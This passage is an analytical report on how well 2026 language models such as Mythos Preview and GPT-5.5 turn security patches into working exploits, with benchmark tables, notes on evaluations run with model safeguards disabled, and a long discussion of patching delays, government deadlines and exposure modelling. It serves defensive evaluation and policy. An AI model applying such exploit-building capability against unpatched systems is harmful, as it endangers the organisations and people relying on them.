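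The eight publicly available models reached the patched code for nearly every flaw and often caused a crash, but they almost always failed to get past the heap sandbox. Only GPT-5.5 got past it, for a single flaw, and it could run its own code only when using OpenAI's agent software. In the standard set-up, Mythos Preview ran its own code with 18 of the 41 flaws.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the same test, also counts runs in which the test software coached the model, for instance by urging it to use its remaining turns. Including those runs brings Mythos Preview's total to 21. The account also reports that one other model ran its own code for two flaws, where Lee and Brumley report one. The public leaderboard may have changed in the week between Lee and Brumley's paper and Anthropic's account.

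The weaker models' results depended heavily on the type of flaw. Several public models gained some control over memory through flaws in WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser, but none did so through flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Mythos Preview exploited both kinds, so a defender should not assume that a type of flaw is safe because today's public models can't exploit it.

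### More models succeed when the defences are off

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers many more flaws but gives the models an easier start. Its 898 tasks are built from real flaws. More than half came from open-source projects covered by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to make them fail. The rest came from V8 and the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received an input that triggered the flaw but did not receive the patch. It had two hours to run code with rights it should not have had and retrieve a secret.

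The researchers ran the main test with the models' safeguards disabled, through programmes that give trusted users wider access. They also turned off target defences such as V8's heap sandbox. The models solved these numbers of tasks:

| Model | All tasks (898) | Open-source programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
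| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview had the highest totals, but GPT-5.5 exploited almost twice as many kernel flaws as Mythos Preview. The kernel result is an exception to Cheng and colleagues' statement that Mythos Preview consistently outperformed every other model.

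The V8 column matters more for unhardened systems. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 on V8 in ExploitBench, but in ExploitGym it leads by only 38 to 27. The most likely reason is that the heap sandbox was on in ExploitBench and off in ExploitGym, though the tests also use different flaws and ExploitGym's models started with a triggering input. If the sandbox is the reason, Mythos Preview's main advantage is in getting past defences, and an attacker whose target lacks them could succeed with a weaker model. Wang and colleagues also found that turning standard defences back on substantially reduced the number of successes, though some exploits still worked.

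GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, including failures, or roughly $260 per working exploit. The Windows exploits in Anthropic's N-day study cost about $1,960 each. GPT-5.5's exploits probably cost less in large part because its tasks lacked some defences and included an input that triggered the vulnerability.

Some of the scores may be too low. Mythos Preview spent an average of 102 of the 120 minutes on each task, so it must often have run out of time. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes and solved fewer tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which spent 67. Opus 4.7 may have refused some of the work because of its training, even with other safeguards off.

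GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, solved only four tasks. But the security company Forescout reports that half the models it tested could build working exploits, and that Kimi K2.5, also open-weight, was one of the two most capable. The other was Opus 4.6, which solved only 15 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. So Kimi K2.5 may be able to build simple exploits and still be far behind Mythos Preview.

### Finding a flaw is a different skill from exploiting it

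A model can be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. When Fang and colleagues withheld the descriptions of the flaws, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of 15 cases but could exploit only one of the five. Two years later, the public models in ExploitBench showed a similar gap between reaching a flaw and using it to control the program.

A model can often find a flaw by reading the code and noticing a missing check. To exploit it, the model has to work out how memory is arranged while the program runs and then combine several partial abilities, each building on the last. This takes many steps. Successful runs in ExploitGym averaged 226 model calls for Mythos Preview and 257 for GPT-5.5. A mistake in any essential step can leave the attacker with only a crash.

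The patch for an N-day reveals much of what an attacker would otherwise have to find. Two models could also be equally good at finding flaws even if only one could exploit them. A developer who tested a new model mainly on finding unknown flaws could therefore misjudge how dangerous the model is to unpatched systems.

Being able to find new flaws helps even an attacker who already has one to work with. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but Wang and colleagues did not count 69 of them because the model did not use the intended flaw. For Opus 4.6, they counted 15 successes and excluded 21. Excluding these successes is right for measuring N-day exploitation, but it understates what the same model could do to a program with several flaws.

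### Did the models already know the answers?

Old flaws often have public exploits, which may be in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. A model that can reproduce a 2023 exploit from its training data is a danger to machines left unpatched since 2023, but its score on tests that use old flaws would be a poor guide to how well it could develop an exploit from a new patch.

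To check whether a model is only remembering exploits, researchers usually test it on flaws disclosed after its training data ends. GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 such flaws in the 2024 study, but this is weak evidence because it could look up exploits on the web. Pu and colleagues have better evidence because their models had no internet access. The stronger model crashed the kernel with 59 per cent of the flaws patched before its training data ended and 52 per cent of those patched afterwards. For the weaker model, the figures were 48 and 45 per cent. Neither difference is statistically significant, but with only 100 flaws, the comparison could miss a fairly large effect, perhaps even 20 percentage points. The results show that the models did not succeed only by remembering, though memory may have helped.

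Anthropic has also tested models on newer flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Cheng and colleagues chose 12 exploits reported after the training data of all the tested models ended, so memory is an unlikely explanation for the results. Mythos Preview had to find the flaws as well as exploit them. It was the only model to exploit every flaw, and it took $35 million in simulation, about 75 per cent more than the next best model. But 12 exploits is a small sample, and smart contracts are very different from browsers and operating systems.

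ExploitBench is more open to the objection because its flaws come from a public tracker of V8 exploits, and at least one has a CVE number from 2023. That flaw also provides the best evidence that Mythos Preview was not just copying. The public exploits for it worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique. This is a single case, and the model may well have learned related techniques from its training data, but the result is hard to explain as memorisation.

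In ExploitGym, a second AI agent reviews each successful exploit and rejects it if it reproduces a known public one. This helps exclude copied exploits, but the reviewer can miss a copy that the model has rewritten.

Any fixed set of flaws becomes less useful as a test with age. Lee and Brumley have published their test software and the full records of the public models' attempts, which lets others check the work, but developers may also train future models on those records, deliberately or not. If they do, a near-perfect score on the same 41 flaws would be weaker evidence of ability than the score of 18 was in May 2026, unless the model did equally well on new flaws.

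### Who ran the tests

University researchers measured some of these abilities on models that anyone could use. These measurements include the kernel and web studies and most of the ExploitBench results for models from companies other than Anthropic. These results alone show that public models can turn many patches into crashes within minutes and for a few dollars.

Evidence for the stronger claim, that a model can regularly build full exploits, depends much more on the models' developers. Every result for Mythos Preview depends on Anthropic, which controlled access to the model. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and records to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 in ExploitGym. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the ExploitGym paper, although its academic authors designed the test. The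 90 per cent on CVE-Bench is OpenAI's own figure, and Anthropic helped to develop the smart-contract test and ran it on its own models.

Anthropic is unlikely to have fabricated the ExploitBench exploits, since outsiders checked them and the scoring is automatic. Outsiders would find it harder to notice if a developer had chosen settings that favoured its own model. GPT-5.5's result is useful here because it comes from a competitor's model and supports the same conclusion, at least against targets without their usual defences.

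In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months. Independent researchers could then repeat the tests, unless the new models' safeguards blocked them.

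## Why do so many systems stay unpatched and unhardened?

An exploit that a model builds in an hour is useful only against machines that lack the fix, and many machines lack it for weeks or months. In Verizon's latest annual data breach study, organisations took a median of 43 days to finish patching a flaw that attackers were already using. The credit-rating company Moody's puts the median at 87 days. Some of this delay is due to neglect, but updates can also break the systems they protect, some equipment rarely gets updates, and AI has greatly increased the number of fixes.

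### What the delay figures measure

Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which includes Citrix Bleed. CyberScoop reports that Verizon measured the time from detecting a flaw to fully patching it. The median was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws, down from 38 per cent. The median presumably leaves out the roughly three quarters that they did not fully fix, so the typical delay is probably longer.

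The data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, so the stronger models of 2026 cannot have caused the slowdown.

The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, also measures the delay for each flaw on each machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) puts that median at nine days, unchanged from before. The two medians are compatible because a company may fix most of its laptops within nine days and then need another month for the ones that are switched off, broken or forgotten. Four weeks after a flaw entered the catalogue, 35 per cent of cases were still open, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. About 9 per cent had no prospect of being closed soon.

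Abbasi blames the workload. The number of cases rose 78 per cent in a year, to 527 million, and organisations closed more of them than ever before. Verizon suggests that the figures may show a limit on how fast any process that depends on human decisions can patch systems. Abbasi concludes that only automation will close the gap.

Qualys sells automated patching, and its data only partly support this conclusion. Organisations had patched faster two years in a row before falling back to their 2023 pace, and a minority regularly patch likely targets days or weeks before CISA lists them. Abbasi also does not separate growth in flaws from growth in the number of machines Qualys scans. Still, a heavier workload explains the slowdown better than neglect does, since the median for a single machine did not change.

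Moody's published its figures on 19 October 2026, using data that the security-ratings company Bitsight collected in February. They cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the median time to patch was 87 days for known exploited flaws and 107 days for the rest, so evidence of real attacks speeds up patching by only about three weeks. Moody's seems to count from a flaw's disclosure and Verizon from its detection, which may explain part of the difference between Moody's 87 days and Verizon's 43. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* gives an earlier Moody's figure of 59 days, but it covered only flaws used in ransomware attacks, at companies that Moody's rates.

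| Median delay | Flaws | What the figure measures | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Known exploited | Detection to fix, for one flaw on one machine | Qualys |
| 43 days | Known exploited | Detection to complete patching in an organisation | Verizon |
| 59 days | Used in ransomware attacks | Time to fix at companies rated by Moody's | Moody's |
| 87 days | Known exploited | Time to patch, apparently from disclosure | Moody's and Bitsight |
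| 107 days | No known exploitation | Time to patch, apparently from disclosure | Moody's and Bitsight |

### One patch on its way through a company

On 10 November 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Outlook, its email program, that attackers were already using. According to Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026), opening a specially made message file caused Outlook to connect to the attacker's machine. The connection could reveal a scrambled form of the user's password, which the attacker could then use to impersonate the user.

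To install this fix, a company must first know which of its computers run the affected versions of Outlook. In ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*, Daniel Bechenea of the testing company Pentest-Tools says that the organisations most at risk lack an inventory of their systems and a record of who is responsible for each one. A computer that nobody has listed will stay unpatched, however quickly the company patches the others.

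Next, the company has to decide what to install first. Microsoft fixed 1,094 flaws of its own that day, and the Outlook flaw was the only one it rated as low as "moderate". A team working in order of severity would have reached it last. Severity has been a poor guide lately, since this was the third month in a row in which the flaw under attack was rated below "critical".

Many specialists instead recommend starting with the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti notes that CISA had added only 217 flaws to its catalogue of exploited flaws by November, while some 95,000 across all vendors had received CVE numbers, a ratio of about one in 440. But the catalogue is incomplete. Security Point Break (2026) cites a count by the security company Recorded Future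 of 161 flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2025, more than the catalogue listed for that period. The catalogue also records only past attacks. If attackers have used so few flaws partly because exploits were hard to build, the catalogue will be a weaker guide to future attacks once models make exploits easy to build.

Companies also need time to test updates, which can break the custom or older software they often run. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、2026年11月の月例更新* (2026) lists several faults that followed earlier Windows 11 updates and were fixed in November's. Since October's update, some users could not add certain shared printers. Some USB audio devices had stopped working after recent security updates. After an optional October update, some remote desktop connections failed, which could cause an outage at a company that runs its servers through remote desktop. A company that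 installs every update on the first day will sometimes discover such a fault itself, perhaps on all its machines at once.

After testing, someone has to approve the interruption. Many companies allow changes to important systems only during fixed periods, called change windows, and a patch that misses one waits for the next. The team also needs to know which other systems depend on the one it will restart. Rik Ferguson of Forescout tells ITPro that the companies that patch fast without trouble have fewer approval bottlenecks and fewer unknowns, and have divided their networks to limit the damage from a bad update.

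Installing the patch is usually the quickest part, although most Windows updates take effect only after a restart, which users often put off. Someone then has to check that the patch was installed. The Outlook fix was in the Office updates, so a company that had installed only Windows updates would still have been vulnerable. A patch also does not remove an intruder who is already inside, as with the stolen Citrix sessions.

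The published medians don't show how many days each of these steps takes. But the nine-day median for a single machine suggests that installing a patch is not the main reason organisations need 43 days to finish. The last machines take much longer, and they are probably the ones that are hard to find, hard to restart or important to keep running.

### Equipment that rarely gets a patch

Operational technology, the computers that control physical processes in power grids, water treatment plants and factories, is among the slowest to get patches. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing by an AI policy institute, cites a 2024 survey in which only 15 per cent of industrial organisations applied patches monthly or more often. In most sectors, organisations patched quarterly or less often. Forty-eight per cent named a shortage of staff or expertise as a main barrier, and 47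 per cent named worries about downtime.

The survey comes from TXOne Networks, which sells security products for industrial equipment and benefits if customers think patching is failing. It had 150 respondents, so the 15 per cent is only about 22 organisations. Even if the respondents were typical of the industry, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 20 per cent. But even at 20 per cent, about four in five organisations would still patch less than once a month.

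The reluctance is understandable, because restarting a controller may mean stopping the process it controls, whereas restarting an office computer only interrupts its user for a few minutes. Hospitals, too, often cannot take systems offline when staff need them. Much of their equipment also runs software that only the manufacturer can update, so a hospital with a vulnerable scanner may have to wait for the manufacturer even if a fix for the scanner's operating system has been available for months.

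Edge devices, such as Citrix's NetScaler, connect an organisation's network to the internet. They are easier for attackers to reach, and updating one can cut off everyone who works through it. In Krebs on Security, Goettl estimates that 44 per cent of the flaws newly known to be exploited in 2026 are in edge devices and IT management products. About four in ten are in operating systems, browsers and similar software, which he says continuous patching can fix quickly. Goettl works for Ivanti, which sells patching software, so he has little reason to understate what patching can do. If he is right, even perfect automatic updates on ordinary computers and servers would leave attackers with more than half of the flaws they use now.

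Some systems will never get another patch. The makers of older industrial equipment may have stopped supporting it, so nobody will fix the flaws that researchers find in it. Makers can also extend support. Microsoft planned to end Windows 10 updates in October 2025 but has extended them twice, now until October 2027, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Apple sometimes repairs older versions of its phone software. Such extensions protect people who can't replace their machines, but give everyone else a reason to delay replacing theirs.

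Systems go unhardened for much the same reasons they go unpatched. Dividing up an old network or switching off an outdated login method takes time from the same staff who install patches, and can break things. Staff are scarcest in emerging markets, where Moody's found that firms are more exposed to unpatched flaws, according to SecureWorld's *The Vulnerability Velocity*. Companies with large networks also have more unpatched flaws. Some systems are left open by mistake. TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, an opinion piece by the head of the security company Intruder, gives the example of a database left reachable from the internet, which an attacker may be able to enter without exploiting any listed flaw.

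### More flaws found means more patches to install

In 2025 about 48,000 flaws received CVE numbers, a fifth more than in 2024. The 95,000 that Goettl counts for 2026 are almost twice as many, with several weeks of the year still to go. The increase is even sharper in Microsoft's monthly updates, for which ITHome's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026) gives these counts from the news site BleepingComputer:

| Month | Flaws fixed in 2025 | Flaws fixed in 2026 |
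|---|---|---|
| January | 159 | 112 |
| February | 63 | 59 |
| June | 66 | 206 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| August | 111 | 421 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 |

Other counts for November are lower, at 1,093 or 1,094, mainly because they leave out 142 flaws in the Edge browser. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* calls November's total a new record, but October's was higher. The total for the year is less certain than the trend, because ITHome gives 5,155 but its own monthly figures add up to 5,425.

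At the start of 2026 Microsoft was fixing fewer flaws than a year earlier, so the surge began in the summer. Microsoft credits AI with finding many of the flaws. Other companies' updates have grown too. In November, the business-software maker SAP released its largest ever set of fixes, about twice its average for the year, and a single Chrome release fixed 213 flaws.

Organisations will have more flaws to patch. Intruder's chief executive cites Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The partners reportedly found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. In May 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". Computer Weekly quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as writing that skilled people with AI can now exploit years of accumulated weaknesses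 in software "at scale and at pace". He expects a "forced correction" across both commercial and open-source software.

This is mostly good for a computer that installs updates within a day, because attackers can no longer use the repaired flaws against it. The benefit is much less clear for a computer that gets its updates after six weeks, because each fix also gives attackers a new N-day to work on. If the number of fixes rises tenfold and the delay stays the same, a typical machine will have roughly ten times as many published, unpatched flaws at any time. The actual increase will vary, since no machine runs every Microsoft product.

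The Costa Rica News reports that a researcher used AI to find a set of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. PHP's developers released a fix on 21 October 2026. A cloud provider had seen one attempted attack four days earlier, but new ways to exploit the flaws appeared within hours of the fix, and larger-scale attacks soon followed. The article relies on a security company, SISAP, and doesn't show that the attackers used AI.

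The work of installing fixes has grown much less than their number because Microsoft bundles them. In November, seven updates fixed 174 Office flaws, and one fixed nine flaws in the Exchange email server. But bundling makes testing harder. Each update changes many more parts of a program, and if one change breaks something important, the company installing it usually has to delay all the others too. HotHardware expects companies to need more time for testing as updates grow (*Microsoft Smashes Patch Tuesday Record With 974 Security Fixes*).

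Developers also have a backlog of bug reports to work through. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of two bug-reporting programmes, including the one for the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, to such a backlog. Many open-source projects depend on maintainers with little time or money. Developers cannot simply slow down to spare their customers extra patches, because a flaw that AI has found but nobody has fixed is a zero-day for anyone else who finds it.

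### Ways to patch faster

Automatic updates save the most time because they remove most of the steps inside an organisation. The NCSC recommends that organisations "update by default", which SQ Magazine lists among the five principles of the guidance the agency reissued in May 2026. The main risk is that a faulty update reaches every machine before anyone notices. The NCSC therefore also advises organisations to test updates and consider installing them in stages, which brings back some of the delay.

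Many organisations could probably automate more of their updates. According to Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026), most high-risk cases are on computers that are not critical to the business, where an occasional fault does little harm. Qualys sells such automation, but the claim seems plausible because most organisations have far more office computers than critical servers. Automating updates on the less critical computers would free staff for the systems that need care.

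Patching without a restart, which Microsoft calls hotpatching, removes another cause of delay, but some updates still need a restart. In November 2026, customers using hotpatching on one edition of Windows Server 2022 had to restart because that month's update was a new baseline.

Software makers can also release fixes more often, as Mozilla now does with Firefox. Google released another Chrome update about a week after the one with 213 fixes, repairing nine more flaws, one of them a zero-day. On a monthly schedule, users might have waited weeks for that repair. Frequent updates take almost no effort for people whose browsers update themselves, but a company that tests every version has to test more often or skip some releases.

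### Deadlines set by governments

The US government will require its agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws faster, while letting them leave others for later. CISA (2026) issued the new rules, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on 10 June, partly because it said AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026. Until then, agencies have 15 days to patch flaws in systems that face the internet and about two weeks for those in the KEV catalogue, according to Automox, a company that sells patching software.

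A new deadline depends on four things: whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether outsiders can reach the machine through a public network, whether attackers can reliably automate an attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all 16 combinations:

| Flaw and machine | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
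|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploited, publicly reachable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Known exploited, not reachable | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Not known exploited, publicly reachable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not known exploited, not reachable | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |

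CISA considers an attack automatable if attackers can reliably automate finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it. An AI model that builds exploits from patches automates the second step, so agencies may have to treat many more flaws as automatable. For a flaw that gives total control of a publicly reachable machine, this would shorten the deadline from 14 days to three, even before the first known attack. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will require providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the providers have evidence otherwise.

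The bottom row of the table seems too lenient for flaws like the Windows ones that Mythos Preview exploited. On an internal machine, with no known attacks, an agency could leave such a flaw unpatched for 60 days or even until the next major upgrade. An intruder with a stolen password would have plenty of time to exploit the flaw. In practice the risk may be smaller, because Windows fixes arrive together and the most urgent one determines when a machine gets them all.

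The law firm Wiley Rein makes the opposite criticism of the three-day deadline. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), it calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will mistake them for a standard that every organisation should meet. It also notes that agencies may lack the information to judge whether an attack is automatable, and that the rules don't cover flaws without a patch.

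A three-day deadline is ambitious when the median is 43 days, though it applies to only a small part of an agency's flaws. It is uncertain whether agencies will comply. SecurityWeek reports that CISA's 2021 directive did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines. Cloud providers have more to lose, since FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any that don't follow its new rules by 7 March 2027.

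Britain relies more on advice and certification. In 2024, the NCSC suggested updating internet-facing services within five days, operating systems and applications within a week, and internal systems within two weeks, with shorter times when attacks are widespread, The Stack reported. Under the version of Cyber Essentials in force since April 2026, an organisation that wants this government-backed certificate must install high-risk and critical updates within 14 days of release, according to ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials*. An organisation that misses the deadline now fails automatically, according to TechRadar's *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials’ new rules*. But organisations that don't need the certificate can ignore the rule.

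All these deadlines are longer than the hours Mythos Preview needed, so they can limit how long a machine stays open to an exploit but can't ensure that the patch is installed first.

### Protection that does not depend on the patch

An organisation that cannot patch at once can sometimes block the attack by switching off the vulnerable feature, restricting who may connect, or taking the system off the internet. FedRAMP accepts such measures from cloud providers, which may not need to fully repair a flaw if they make it unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically. These measures can take minutes, but they may also shut out legitimate users. The organisation also has to keep track of the unpatched flaw, because a later change to the network could expose it again.

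Some systems never needed to be exposed to the internet, and removing that exposure permanently avoids the race to patch them before attackers exploit them. The NCSC advises organisations that are short of time to patch the systems at the edge of their networks first. It recommends replacing, or adding safeguards to, equipment that can no longer receive updates, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. Replacement is more thorough, but it is expensive when the old computer controls a machine that would otherwise last another twenty years.

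Segmentation, which divides a network into parts with limited traffic between them, can protect a machine that will stay unpatched. For example, an intruder who takes over an office laptop has no direct way to reach a factory's controllers. Segmentation also makes faster patching safer, since a faulty update in one part is less likely to stop the rest. Most of the expense is in the preparation, because staff have to find out which systems need to communicate. If they block a connection that a forgotten process depends on, they cause an outage.

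In the long run, software makers could remove many of these flaws at the source. The NCSC suggests they adopt memory-safe languages, according to CyberMaterial. These languages normally stop a program from reading or overwriting memory outside the data it is working on. This would probably have prevented Citrix Bleed, which leaked the contents of a device's memory, but it would not have prevented the Outlook flaw, in which the program connected to an outside address without showing its usual warning. Rewriting old software is slow and can introduce new mistakes, and the new version still has to reach the machines that run the old one.

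A software maker can also make a whole class of flaws much harder to exploit without fixing each one. V8's heap sandbox, which stopped almost every public model in ExploitBench, is one example. Microsoft's November update included such a protection for NTLM, the old Windows login method whose secrets the Outlook flaw exposed. Windows computers now offer by default to sign their NTLM messages, which makes it harder for an attacker to pass a user's login on to another machine.

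Such protections can be disruptive. The same update made Windows stricter about signed scripts in PowerShell, a tool administrators use to automate their work, and some scripts that used to pass now fail until someone corrects them. A company with hundreds of old scripts may therefore put off the update, which leaves its computers without the new NTLM protection or that month's patches.

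## How much does a faster exploit add to the exposure?

A machine patched after six weeks is open to attack for part of that time even if the exploit takes a month to appear. An exploit that is ready on day 1 lengthens that exposure. The relative increase is much larger for a machine patched within a week, because it would normally have been safe long before the exploit arrived.

### A simple model

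Suppose a fix comes out on day 0 and an organisation patches half of its unpatched systems every h days. The share still unpatched on day t is 2^(-t/h). If h is 5, half the systems are unpatched on day 5 and a quarter on day 10.

One way to measure exposure is to count a system-day for every day that one system is unpatched while attackers have a working exploit. If the exploit is ready on day T, each system contributes (h / ln 2) × 2^(-T/h) days on average, which is the area under the curve from day T onwards. Moving the exploit from day 30 to day 1 therefore multiplies exposure by 2^(29/h). For 1,000 systems, the model gives these totals:

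| Days to patch half of what remains (h) | System-days, exploit on day 30 | System-days, exploit on day 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 113 | 6,280 | 56 times |
| 9 | 1,290 | 12,000 | 9 times |
| 43 | 38,200 | 61,000 | 1.6 times |

This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real organisation. The 43-day figure is Verizon's median time to finish a patch across an organisation, and the nine-day figure is Qualys' median for a single machine. Neither is exactly a half-life, but they give a realistic range.

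A faster exploit alone causes the largest relative increase in exposure for organisations that patch promptly. The organisation with h = 43 used to have about 340 times as much exposure as the one with h = 5, but with the faster exploit it has only about ten times as much. The slower organisation still has the larger absolute increase, with 22,800 extra system-days compared with about 6,200.

For slow patchers, though, the number of flaws that attackers can exploit probably matters more than the speed. If attackers were going to exploit a flaw on day 30 anyway, a faster exploit adds those 22,800 system-days, but a flaw that nobody would otherwise have exploited adds the full 61,000. So if cheap exploits doubled the number of flaws that attackers use, the extra flaws would harm the slow organisation more than the added speed does.

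### What the model leaves out

In practice, patching slows over time. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) tracks critical flaws from the day CISA lists them as exploited. On that day 85 per cent of vulnerable machines were still unpatched, falling to 63 per cent after a week, 33 per cent after three weeks and 12 per cent after 90 days. The unpatched share halved about every 16 days during the first three weeks and about every 47 days after that. If it had kept halving every 16 days, fewer than 2 per cent of machines would have been unpatched on day 90.

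On this curve, moving the exploit from day 30 to day 1 would slightly more than double the exposure up to day 90. That is much closer to the result for the slow organisation than to the 56-fold increase, because the machines patched last account for so many of the days of exposure.

The model also counts every exposed day as equally dangerous, which leaves out how hardening and the other steps of an attack can hinder an attacker. Organisations patch somewhat faster when they hear of attacks, so an early exploit that attackers use openly would shorten h a little.

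Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It leaves out intruders who got in before the patch and stayed. Intruders also need less time than they used to. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual summary of its investigations, reports that the median time between a first break-in and the hand-over to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). For open-source software, the exploit may be ready before day 0, as it could have been for Firefox.

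### Minus seven days

In the most quoted statistic on exploit speed, Kutscher estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, "meaning exploitation is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". The mean for 2018 and 2019 was 63 days. If attackers now exploit vulnerabilities before the patch on average, it might seem not to matter how quickly they can work from one.

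But the mean covers only flaws that attackers did exploit, and mixes zero-days with N-days. A few early attacks can make it negative. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, though nine of the ten flaws were N-days. A shift towards zero-days, which attackers exploit without learning anything from the patch, could therefore lower the mean even if nobody had become faster at exploiting N-days.

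The sample is also small. Qualys notes that the 2024 average of minus one day came from 112 exploited flaws, so a handful of long-running spying campaigns could change it by days.

As with Citrix Bleed, counting only the first attack leaves out attacks that come after the patch. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server as a zero-day, and three more exploited it after the patches came out, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In an example from Qualys, attackers had a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, the operating system on many of its network devices, 30 days before disclosure. Organisations then took 263 days on average to patch it, so about nine-tenths of the exposure came after disclosure.

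Some accounts also omit the minus sign. The Costa Rica News gives the mean as "under seven days", which makes a statistic dominated by zero-days look like a measure of how fast attackers exploit published flaws.

Mandiant does not attribute the fall to AI either. Kutscher writes that the company does not consider 2025 a year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures.

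### Zero Day Clock

The website Zero Day Clock shows an even steeper fall. It measures the time from a flaw's publication in the US National Vulnerability Database to the first confirmed attack. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created the site and that many well-known security specialists have signed its call to action. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* groups flaws by the year in their CVE number and gives the results below, as of 11 May 2026. The last column, which is not from the site, shows roughly the longest delay that could have appeared in the data by that date.

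| CVE year | Exploited flaws | Median delay (days) | Exploited by the day of publication | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% | 8 years |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% | 5 years |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% | 3 years |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 54% | 16 months |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 68% | 4 months |

Recent years would look fast even if attackers had not changed, because the table cannot yet include flaws that they will first exploit years after publication. A flaw published in 2026 and first exploited in 2028, for example, will raise the 2026 median when it is added. The 2026 figure is the least reliable, since it rests on 44 flaws and four months of data.

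The early years have the opposite problem, because delays can look too long. CISA started its catalogue of exploited flaws in November 2021, so if attackers used a 2018 flaw within a week but nobody recorded the attack until the catalogue opened, the delay looks like three years. Zero Day Clock partly corrects for this by using the date of public exploit code for some older flaws. But publishing code is not an attack, as the site says elsewhere.

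Jericho (2026) makes the point about sparse early data and several others in *Zero Day Clock*, the most detailed published criticism of the site. In March the site gave two definitions of its measure, the time until confirmed exploitation and the time until an exploit is available. An early version had also counted proofs of concept on the code-sharing site GitHub. A CVE entry can also appear long after the flaw became public. Jericho's example is a flaw in the email program Sendmail that was disclosed in 1983 but has a CVE number from 1999. The site counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers use it after its disclosure but before its CVE entry.

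This may explain why Zero Day Clock had 320 zero-days for 2024 when VulnDB, a commercial database that tracks real disclosure dates, had 89. Jericho works on VulnDB, so he has an interest in the comparison, and he concedes that the skew is nearly impossible to prove without Zero Day Clock's raw data. Zero Day Clock has since published instructions for reproducing its numbers and an audit, which confirmed that the calculations follow the stated rules but could not show that those rules suit the question.

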